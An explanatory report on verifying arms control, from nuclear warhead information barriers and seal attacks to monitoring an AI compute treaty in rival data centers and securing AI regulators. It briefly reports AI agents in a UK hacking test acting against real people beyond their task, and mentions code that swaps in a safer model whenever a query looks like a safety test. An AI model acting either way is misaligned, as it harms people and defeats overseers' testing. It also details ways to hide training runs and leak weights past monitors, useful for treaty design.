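An inspector who doubts a company's logs could bring in a separate measuring instrument, but then the company has to trust the instrument. Nuclear arms control experts have worked on this problem for more than thirty years. As Princeton Alumni Weekly explained, past negotiations focused on missiles, bombers and submarines, where inspectors can easily count the warheads, but did not address how to verify a warhead itself. A treaty that also limited warheads in storage would need a way to show that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real weapon and not a dummy.

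All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so inspectors could measure the gamma rays and neutrons it gives off. But a detailed measurement would reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how it is arranged. Every nuclear state keeps this secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the secret measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only a permitted answer, such as a red or green light. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers about whether a mass is above it would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 8 grams (8,000 / 2¹⁰). The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and fix them in the instrument.

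### Certification and authentication

The host needs to confirm that the instrument cannot leak secrets, either by design or through a malfunction. This is called *certification*. The inspector needs to confirm that the answer comes from a true measurement and that the host cannot change it with a hidden switch. This is called *authentication*. According to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), no system in thirty years of research had satisfied both sides at once.

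A check that reassures one side can make the other side trust the equipment less. Suppose the inspector brings a detector, and the host opens it to look for a hidden transmitter. The host could have added a switch while it was open, so the inspector wants to examine it again. The inspector could also tamper with it during that examination, so the host then has to repeat its own check. After the measurement, the inspector wants to take the detector home to look for tampering, but the host cannot let it leave because it may still contain secret data.

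The host usually supplies the equipment. A practical reason, according to *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010), is that anything inside a nuclear facility has to meet the host's own safety and security rules. Using the host's equipment makes certification easier and authentication much harder. As Glaser put it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light."

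### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began working out how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. The two countries could have first converted the material into forms that reveal nothing about weapons, but this might have taken decades. Shea, who ran the agency's side of the project, wrote in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the three parties considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

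They chose to check a few agreed properties, called *attributes*, behind an information barrier. A laboratory in Sarov that designs Russia's nuclear weapons built a detector called AVNG to specifications it had developed with American experts. The detector had three pairs of lights, one for each attribute. According to *Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*, the lights showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material.

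To let inspectors test the detector, its designers gave it two modes. In classified mode it showed only the lights, while in unclassified mode a monitor also displayed the full measurements, which inspectors could compare with the known composition of a test sample. This test would be useless if the detector worked correctly only in unclassified mode, so the designers used two computers. One controlled the mode and the display, and the other made the measurements. Data could travel only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer could not receive the mode setting.

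The laboratory demonstrated AVNG to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes the precautions. The observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the work by telephone each morning and watched a video of it in the afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over unpredictable objects that had to appear in it, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. At one point they chose which plutonium sample the detector would measure next.

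Choosing samples this way is good for catching a detector that always shows green. If each sample is equally likely to be one that should pass or fail, such a detector has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. But the test would miss a detector rigged to give false results only when it picks up a signal absent from the tests, such as a weak radioactive source that the host puts beside real weapons. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication generally gives many layers of confidence rather than certainty.

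The attributes also allow the host to cheat even when the detector is accurate. If a weapon contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, the host could present 2.1 kilograms, pass all three tests and keep the rest.

The initiative had ended seven years before the demonstration. In 2002 new governments in Washington and Moscow declared it a success and left individual states to negotiate agreements with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary of a seminar in Vienna. Shea told the seminar that authentication was one of the problems still unresolved.

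### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. According to Hoibraten (2011), it was the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. Because Norway had no nuclear weapons, Britain could not legally teach it anything about weapon design, which made the secrecy rules stricter. The two countries therefore swapped roles in exercises in 2008 and 2009. Norway played a nuclear state called Torland, and Britain sent the inspectors. According to the UK government (2012), both exercises took place in Norway, and the "Odin class" weapon that Torland pretended to dismantle contained only a source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal with industrial and medical uses.

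The two countries also built an information barrier together. The first prototype confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. Both used separate modules made from commercially available parts, and the project published the software and circuit diagrams, so each side knew how the detector was supposed to work. But they could not tell from the published design whether a particular detector matched it, and the processor was a modern commercial chip, which is much harder to check than the circuits around it.

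### Processors too old to rig

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the processor itself easier to trust. One American detector from the Trilateral Initiative had used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead built a detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. The processor has so little computing power that hiding functions in it would be extremely difficult. Its designers in the 1970s also had no reason to add a secret flaw that would defeat a warhead detector forty years later.

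The detector follows the *template* approach, which compares each weapon with a reference weapon instead of checking attributes. Inspectors could choose the reference themselves, for example by picking a warhead at random from a missile. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. If group *i* contains *Tᵢ* gamma rays for the reference and *Mᵢ* for the new item, the computer calculates

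χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*.

A larger total means a worse match. A group that should contain 10,000 gamma rays adds 1 to the total if it contains 10,100, and 100 if it contains 11,000. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their test and left the real value to negotiators. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the pair another 150 times. The results separated the two cases completely.

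The test used small laboratory sources and no adversary, so it shows that the old processor is powerful enough but not that the detector can withstand a hostile state. Factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip is old, or at least that it matches the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking chips with high-resolution X-rays. The detector also has newer parts, including a power supply module and a custom circuit board. It also has to store the template, which is secret.

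### Comparing weapons without measuring the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their idea comes from *zero-knowledge proofs*, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

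1. The host presents a reference weapon that both sides accept as genuine and a second item that it says is identical.
2. The host secretly prepares two sets of *bubble detectors*, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. It preloads both with a "negative" of the reference weapon, with more bubbles wherever the weapon lets fewer neutrons through.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use with which item.
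4. A machine sends neutrons through each item into its detectors, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

Suppose the reference weapon lets 1,800 neutrons reach one detector. The host preloads that detector with 3,200 bubbles, so the final count is 5,000. If the host sets up every detector to end at 5,000, a matching item produces that count everywhere, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns only that the items match. A fake that let 2,600 neutrons reach the first detector would produce a count of 5,800 there.

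A cheating host could preload one set with a negative of the fake, but this works only if the inspector uses that set with the fake. The host therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance, about 3 percent, of passing five. Cheating could also reveal some of the host's secrets, because a count other than 5,000 gives information about the items.

Bubble detectors need no electronics, so this method leaves much less equipment for either side to rig. The inspector still has to know that the reference weapon is genuine and that nobody switched the detectors after the random choice. The 2014 results came from computer simulations, but Philippe and colleagues later compared objects this way in a physical experiment, as reported in Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

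### Seals and cameras

Nearly all of these schemes rely on tamper-evident seals to show that nobody has opened a container or instrument while the inspectors were away. *Defeating* a seal means opening it and then resealing or replacing it without leaving traces that inspectors would find.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, spent years trying to defeat tamper-indicating seals. Johnston and Garcia (1996) reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that the team had defeated all 94 designs it had studied, using cheap and simple tools. The attacks took 4.3 minutes on average, and the fastest took three seconds. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar added less than a second to the attack. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs, about 19 percent of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston (2006) reported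 in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that the median attack time was 43 seconds.

These times exclude practice and the work of devising the attack, which matters little when the adversary is a state with time to prepare. But Johnston wrote in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that cheap changes could almost always make a seal much better at detecting tampering. Users almost never made such changes, according to Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002). Inspectors also do better if they know which attacks to look for.

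The team also designed what it considered a better kind of seal. An ordinary seal must preserve evidence of tampering until the inspector returns, which gives an intruder time to hide it. An *anti-evidence* seal stores a secret number that only the inspectors know and erases it when someone opens the container. The intruder has no evidence to hide and cannot restore the number. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. The team was promoting its own invention, so an independent attempt to defeat these seals would be better evidence than the team's own claims.

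The IAEA depends heavily on seals because its inspectors are rarely on site. The agency says it carried out more than 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites in 2024, an average of a little over two per site. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, it verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021. Some seals protect the agency's own surveillance cameras.

The agency's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a metal cap with unique markings inside. To check it, inspectors cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Its replacement also has no electronics, but inspectors can check it on the spot by comparing new photographs with ones they took when they attached it. However, this check depends on a digital reader and stored photographs, and Los Alamos lists both seal readers and seal data among the things attackers can tamper with.

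The IAEA also limits how much it relies on any one person or device. It lets a facility's operator either attach seals or remove them, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*. At a storage site in Brazil, it approved a system with redundant seals and surveillance. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes better randomization and advanced technology as key to its inspections.

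### What treaties have used

| Method | Most advanced use |
|---|---|
| IAEA seals and cameras | Routine inspections under safeguards agreements |
| AVNG | Demonstration on plutonium samples in 2009 |
| UK–Norway detector | Prototypes, alongside exercises with a mock weapon |
| Apple IIe detector | Laboratory tests on weak radioactive sources |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Laboratory experiment |

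Only the seals and cameras have become part of a working treaty system, and they are used for an easier task. In a country without nuclear weapons, the IAEA may measure all the nuclear properties of the material and take samples, so it does not need an information barrier. Diplomats were still practicing warhead verification in tabletop exercises in 2026, according to VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026).

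Kütt and Glaser say a lack of trust in the equipment has kept it from being used. Politics explains this at least as well, because no treaty has required warhead measurements and two governments ended the Trilateral Initiative before its detector was ready. The record therefore doesn't show whether a state would refuse a well-designed detector, or whether a determined host could fool one.

### Designing equipment for two suspicious parties

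Choosing at random among several copies of a detector can resolve much of the conflict between certification and authentication. Suppose the host supplies ten. The inspector picks one at random to measure the weapon and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The host keeps the one that measured the weapon, so no secret data leaves the site. If the host rigged all ten, the inspector would find out. If it rigged one, there would be a 10 percent chance that the inspector used that one on the weapon and a 90 percent chance that the inspector took it home and had proof of cheating.

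This works only if the inspector can recognize a rigged detector and the host cannot switch detectors after the choice. A simple device is easier to check completely, and inspectors know what to expect inside a device that both sides designed together. Preventing a switch requires seals or constant observation, which is one reason it matters so much that seals are weak.

Joint design is slow, however. The AVNG experts met twice a year at first and held monthly calls, but Luke thought the project took much too long and lost time as staff left. The project was feasible partly because the two sides had already agreed on three narrow questions. Parties to an AI treaty would also need to agree on narrow questions before anyone could build an instrument for a rival's data center.

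Keeping an instrument off networks removes many opportunities for leaks and tampering, but the inspector may not learn of a problem until the next visit. The IAEA has accepted some risk of leaks and tampering to avoid this delay, for example by approving routine remote data transmission from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) warns that seals and standard encryption do not protect such data well enough when the monitored state has access to the equipment.

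One compromise is to send very little data. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) proposes a monitor that regularly sends a few secret bits meaning "all OK" and erases the secret if it detects an intrusion. Blocking the signal also raises the alarm. An unreliable connection would do the same, so inspectors would have to decide how often to travel to a site for what might be a false alarm.

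## Checking an AI treaty inside a rival's data centers

Inspectors in a rival's data center would face much the same problem as warhead inspectors, because the machines they need to check belong to the other side and hold some of its most valuable secrets. The most detailed plans for such inspections are in reports by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent that has physical possession of the chips and might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

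### Four claims to check

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it passes agreed safety tests before release. Baker and colleagues would break the checking into four claims:

1. The declared work happened as described. A state might pass off the training of a large language model as a climate simulation.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score on the safety tests.
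3. The declared sites did no other large jobs.
4. There are no large undeclared sites.

The tested model must also be the one in use, so Scher and Thiergart would compare the weights and code in the test with those in deployment.

A state that wants to cheat will lie about the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors catch 95 percent of false descriptions but only 40 percent of omitted jobs, the treaty's detection rate is about 40 percent, and better checks on descriptions won't raise it. Equipment inside declared sites can't check the fourth claim, because that requires finding hidden sites.

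### Monitoring chips, cables and power

An inspector would get the fullest view of a chip's work from the chip itself. With *secure boot*, a chip starts only if its system software has an approved signature. That software could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which result. The chip could also keep a count that only goes up, to reveal whether the owner has withheld any certificates. If the count is 5,000 and the inspector has received 4,998 certificates, two are missing. But this requires security features that can withstand attacks by the chip's owner, and recent attacks on server processors suggest that today's features can't. If the flaw is in the hardware, the only remedy may be new chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

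Separate devices avoid this problem because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing machines. A *network tap* copies data from the cables between chips or servers so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Traffic between servers can reach about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap can store only a sample. Links between individual chips are even faster and often proprietary. Inspectors also learn little from encrypted traffic unless they have the keys.

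*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway at the edge of the data center that hashes all traffic for the inspector, without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of the inspector's feed, so the host can confirm that the feed contains only hashes. The gateway also overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, using random numbers that both sides help generate.

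The gateway doesn't prevent a secret training run, but it makes it harder to get the resulting model out of the building. Some leakage remains because an AI model's answers vary slightly when someone recomputes them, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which the host controls every answer and the site runs at full capacity. Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared in 2026, though its designers thought a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months.

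In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip with a current probe clamped around its supply cable. A classifier using these measurements distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly whenever it updates the weights. Training was hardest to detect when it was disguised by mixing small weight updates with ordinary inference. The classifier detected this disguise only 48 to 88 percent of the time when it had not seen it before, but adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent.

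Knowing the kind of work is not enough to rule out a large hidden job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra computing a perfect power meter could miss. The host can change the energy each operation takes, for example by using a different number format or voltage. It can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. If we ignore uncertainty about cooling and idle power, the hidden work as a share of the site's capacity can be as much as

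*h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / *r*ₕ,

where *h* is the share of capacity that the host declares, *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly take, and *r*ₕ is the least a hidden one could take. If the host declares half its capacity, declared operations take 1 to 1.4 units of energy and hidden ones take 0.5, the hidden share can reach 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 40 percent. The hidden work must also fit into the time the machines have free.

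Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent. The limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent only with several further restrictions, including letting the inspector rerun the declared work under known operating conditions. If the A100 result carries over to a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 percent of peak capacity would still be enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 198 days, and 41 percent would be enough to complete it in 29 days.

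### Recomputing a sample

Inspectors would rerun random samples of the declared work, as in Shavit's proof of training, on a *trusted cluster* that both sides secure. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the host controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

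The host can hide cheating in the code. Baker and colleagues describe a fake training program that only copies in weights the host prepared earlier. Another program might switch to a safer model whenever a question looks like a safety test. Inspectors can look for such tricks, for example by requiring the training data to be in a random order that the host couldn't choose.

Inspectors can confirm a declared job by recomputing it, but this doesn't reveal jobs the operator failed to declare. They can use a power meter to put an upper bound on the size of undeclared jobs, but only if recomputation has confirmed that the declared jobs really ran. Otherwise, the power attributed to declared jobs could have gone to undeclared ones.

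### Readiness and security requirements

| Method | Estimate | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Feasible now, according to Scher and Thiergart and Ansari | Long practice in nuclear inspections |
| Secure monitoring built into new chips | At least two years, then over a year to replace most existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Successful attacks on current server processors |
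| Secure processor added to existing chips | One to two years of development, then a year to produce and install (Scher and Thiergart) | Published designs |
| Network taps | Substantial research still needed (Baker and colleagues) | A gateway design and a software simulation |
| Power sensors | Substantial research still needed (Baker and colleagues) | Tests on single chips |
| Recomputation on a trusted cluster | Mutually trusted computers are "a tall order" (Scher and Thiergart) | Small experiments on detecting forged training records |

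Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024. Two years have now passed, but the estimates would apply to 2026 only if development had begun then with serious government support. Baker and colleagues give no dates, and their doubts about on-chip security also apply to taps and sensors.

The security requirements cover the whole system, from the inspector's own program down through the operating system and firmware to the chip. At each level, someone has to disclose the design, confirm that the actual hardware or software matches it, search it for flaws and fix what they find. This is hardest for chips. To confirm that a chip matches its design, inspectors would grind it away layer by layer, photographing up to 100 layers. This destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample. They would also have to take away the chip designer's usual power to sign firmware updates.

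Scher and Thiergart put more weight on the supply chain. They want both sides to examine the chip designs, monitor the factories for backdoors and test the finished chips. They also want the chips' secret keys to be impossible to extract, and cameras and guards to watch the sites. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose top level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive tests of sample chips. Its designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

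### Whose equipment?

If the host owns the monitoring equipment, it can fake the results. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator controls the software that reads a chip's built-in sensors, so that software could report invented numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and probably stay to guard it.

The host then has a foreign device next to its most secret machines. Researchers have used the same kinds of physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and related methods to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current about 10 million times a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one sample in 256. A host could therefore insist on a much slower probe, which might reduce the danger, though nobody has shown that it would stop a spy. Baker and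 colleagues also propose that both sides use the same simple design, keep the devices off the internet, limit what they can send, and take apart a random selection of them.

*Part III* of the flexHEG reports (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using two processors when the two sides cannot agree on one to trust. Each side makes one, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor is then not enough to falsify a result. But either side could lock the device by making its own processor give a different output, and both must still trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it.

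Random sampling protects much better against mass cheating than against theft. If a factory rigs 1,000 devices and inspectors examine one device in every 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of finding a rigged one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a model. Inspectors sampling at the same rate would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding that device.

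### What carries over from warheads

Joint design, narrow questions and random selection all carry over from warhead inspection, and so does the problem of the reference weapon. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* likens its recording of permitted work to a warhead template, because a check is only as good as the original it uses for comparison. The recording is easy to spoil. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss every sample of the best-hidden training. The monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it worked.

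Plutonium emits neutrons regardless of what its owner wants, but software emits no radiation that inspectors could measure. The closest substitute is a chip's power draw, which the owner can change by rewriting the program. The hardware is also far more complicated, since an H100 chip has about 19 million times as many transistors as the old processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector.

Leaked model weights would also be worse than a leaked warhead design, because someone with the design still has to obtain plutonium and build the weapon, while someone with the weights can run the model at once on ordinary AI chips. Limiting how much data the inspectors' equipment can send out helps protect the weights because the file is so large. At 1,000 bits a day, a one-terabyte model would take 22 million years to leak. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak within a day, and an inspector who already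 had an encrypted copy of the weights could use the key to decrypt it.

### A compromised monitor in year two

Suppose states A and B each have a declared site with 100,000 H100s. A monitoring device in every server keeps a signed log of the server's work, using firmware that both states approved. In the second year, A's inspectors take apart a device from B's site and find that B has altered the firmware to leave certain jobs out of the log. The inspectors had last confirmed that the firmware was genuine a year earlier.

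The signatures on the past year's logs are valid, but they no longer show that the logs are complete. A can still rerun the declared jobs to confirm that they took place. It also knows how many chips B has at the site, but those chips, running at peak speed for a year, could have performed 3 × 10²⁷ operations, 30 times the treaty's threshold. If A has its own power records and can use the 5.9 percent limit, the most B could have hidden falls to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is still above the threshold. A could have ruled out a forbidden run at this site only if it had checked the firmware within the past 198 days.

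A also cannot find out what happened by inspecting again. When a seal fails at a nuclear store, inspectors can remeasure the plutonium to see whether any is missing. But after a forbidden training run, all the chips are still there and look the same. The only product is a file, which B may have copied elsewhere.

To guard against this kind of failure, Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers are chip features, network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. But this redundancy loses much of its value if one flaw can disable several layers.

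The technical layers share weaknesses. The trusted cluster may analyze data from both the taps and the power meters, so an attacker who corrupts it could hide a violation from both. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the taps may need keys from the same chips they are supposed to check. The 5.9 percent limit requires knowing the chips' operating conditions, such as their voltage. If A got those readings from the altered firmware, it must use a much weaker limit. The layers therefore give A real protection only where it kept them separate, for example by using its own power meters and a second cluster with different hardware and software. Human sources are the least likely to be affected by a technical flaw that the other layers share.

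When monitoring leaves doubt, A can restore some confidence within days by asking B to switch off the affected servers. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a verified power-off as the fallback, extended to the whole site if necessary. Inspectors can check that the machines are off without trusting any firmware, but B loses the use of them.

Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to use a less costly measure, which is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and physically limit the data that can pass between groups. Text answers could still get through, but training a model across groups would be impractical. At 50 percent utilization, one group would need 50 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this protection.

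Restoring trust in the monitors takes longer. Inspectors cannot rely on a device's own report that its new firmware is genuine, because malicious firmware could falsify the report. They have to read the memory directly on a random sample of devices, which might take weeks or months. If the flaw is in the hardware, both states need new devices. That would take two to three years, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate for an added secure processor, so full monitoring would return in year four or five.

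Whether the treaty survives until then depends partly on who altered the firmware. In this example A knows it was B, but in practice B might blame a contractor, a criminal group or A itself, which helped write the code. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from questions and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. These steps give B a chance to show that it has stopped, but they cannot prove that B has no secret model from the past year.

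The treaty would probably survive if A thought such a model would give B only a small advantage, and if B accepted the shutdown or the limits on its network. If A feared the model could give B a lasting military lead, A would have a strong reason to leave and start its own forbidden run. The two states could make this less likely by agreeing in advance on the emergency limits and on how often inspectors open the devices. In this example, an inspection every six months would have kept the largest possible hidden run at the site just below the threshold, as long as A's power records and trusted cluster were sound.

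## Regulators and testing institutes as targets

Government offices receive much of what inspectors learn and developers report. If one office holds several developers' secrets, a spy may find it easier to break into that office than into each company. By late 2026, at least four public bodies held or could demand sensitive information about frontier models: a US testing center, Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services.

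### What the offices hold

The US center is part of NIST, the standards body at the Commerce Department. By May 2026, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is now called CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Developers frequently give the center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A hacker would find such a version more useful than the commercial one and might need only a tester's password to use it, though the developer could close a hijacked account.

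The most sensitive possessions of Britain's AI Security Institute may be its tests. The institute says a team spent thousands of hours building them, and that they cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and models' safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has also found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Until developers fix these vulnerabilities, a list of them would help anyone who wants to misuse the models.

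The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports in which developers describe their models' risks and their own security. California's office receives summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

| Office | Access to models | Security it describes or must provide |
|---|---|---|
| US center | Models before release, often without safeguards; NIST's announcement does not specify whether this includes weights | Testing in classified environments where needed |
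| UK institute | Voluntary access before release | Limits on AI agents' internet access and live monitoring of tests |
| EU AI Office | Can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Must request only necessary data, protect it, and delete it once it is no longer needed |
| California's emergency office | None under the reporting law | Must protect reports on internal use and show them only to staff who need them |

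None of these descriptions corresponds to one of RAND's security levels, so a developer cannot tell from them whether its secrets would be as safe with the office as on its own systems. The US government's voluntary testing framework may be more specific, but the White House, which finalized it in August, had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

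The British measures are designed to contain AI agents rather than to prevent theft. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and worked with the NCSC on new controls. Most testing resumed around the end of September. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the controls, including live monitoring, which might also catch an intruder.

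Most of what these offices hold is also much easier to steal than model weights, because the files are smaller. A regulator that wanted to judge Anthropic's weight-security controls, for example, would have to ask for the caveats that the company kept from the public. A security plan with such details might take up 5 megabytes. Over a connection capped at 100 kilobytes per second, copying the plan would take 50 seconds, while copying a one-terabyte model would take 116 days.

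### Four earlier breaches

Attackers have broken into regulators for money, influence and intelligence. In 2016 a group got into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could submit a test filing before the real one, and some put their real earnings in it. The SEC alleged in 2019 that the group took at least 157 earnings announcements before publication and that traders used them to make at least $4.1 million. In one case, according to prosecutors, the hackers copied a filing six minutes after the company uploaded it. A trader then bought $2.4 million of the company's shares before the announcement, which came half an hour after the upload. A trader could profit just as much from knowing in advance that a regulator will restrict an AI company's best model.

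In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency while it was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines and took documents about the one from Pfizer and BioNTech. Some of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021. The agency said the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. It later explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined messages from different people and added their own titles.

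The security plans that high-risk chemical plants submitted to CISA are the closest parallel to developers' plans. They described each plant's weak points and how it guarded them. In January 2024 an intruder entered CISA's database of these plans through a remote-access device made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices against known flaws. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the plans, which it had encrypted with keys the intruder could not reach. But it could not rule out unauthorized access, and it notified the plants in June. CISA still held the plans at the time of the breach, although the law that let it require them had expired in July 2023.

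In December 2024 the US Treasury learned that hackers had used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote-support software, to get into its employees' computers. Storm-0558 had also used a stolen key to get into government mailboxes the year before. The Treasury blamed the 2024 breach on a group backed by the Chinese state, and China denied it. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers got into the computers of Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy. The *Washington Post* and CNN reported that the hackers also targeted the office that runs sanctions and the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Treasury described the documents involved as unclassified, but a company that learned it was about to face sanctions could still move its money first.

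### The federal breaches of November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the *New York Times* reported a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyze public and commercial information. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said that the hackers had not reached classified networks or information and that no other systems were then at risk. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites another source who said the disruption was over. *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes an ODNI official as saying there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems."

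Unclassified information can still help a spy. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that the value lies in seeing what the two agencies do with public information, because analysts' searches reveal their priorities and blind spots. Similarly, a testing institute's list of scheduled tests might contain no secrets about weapons but could show which model worries the government and which dangers it has not thought of.

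That same evening FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, announced that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems." FinCEN collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, so as a regulator it is in much the same position as the AI offices. According to Greig, a spokesperson said investigators had no evidence of a breach of the database for those reports or of the register of company owners. Constantin (2026) noted in *FinCEN hack* that FinCEN had not disclosed what the intruders did reach. The bureau took some systems offline, gave banks until December 30 to file, and asked those who urgently needed to report something to the police to call a hotline, a backup that doesn't need the damaged computers.

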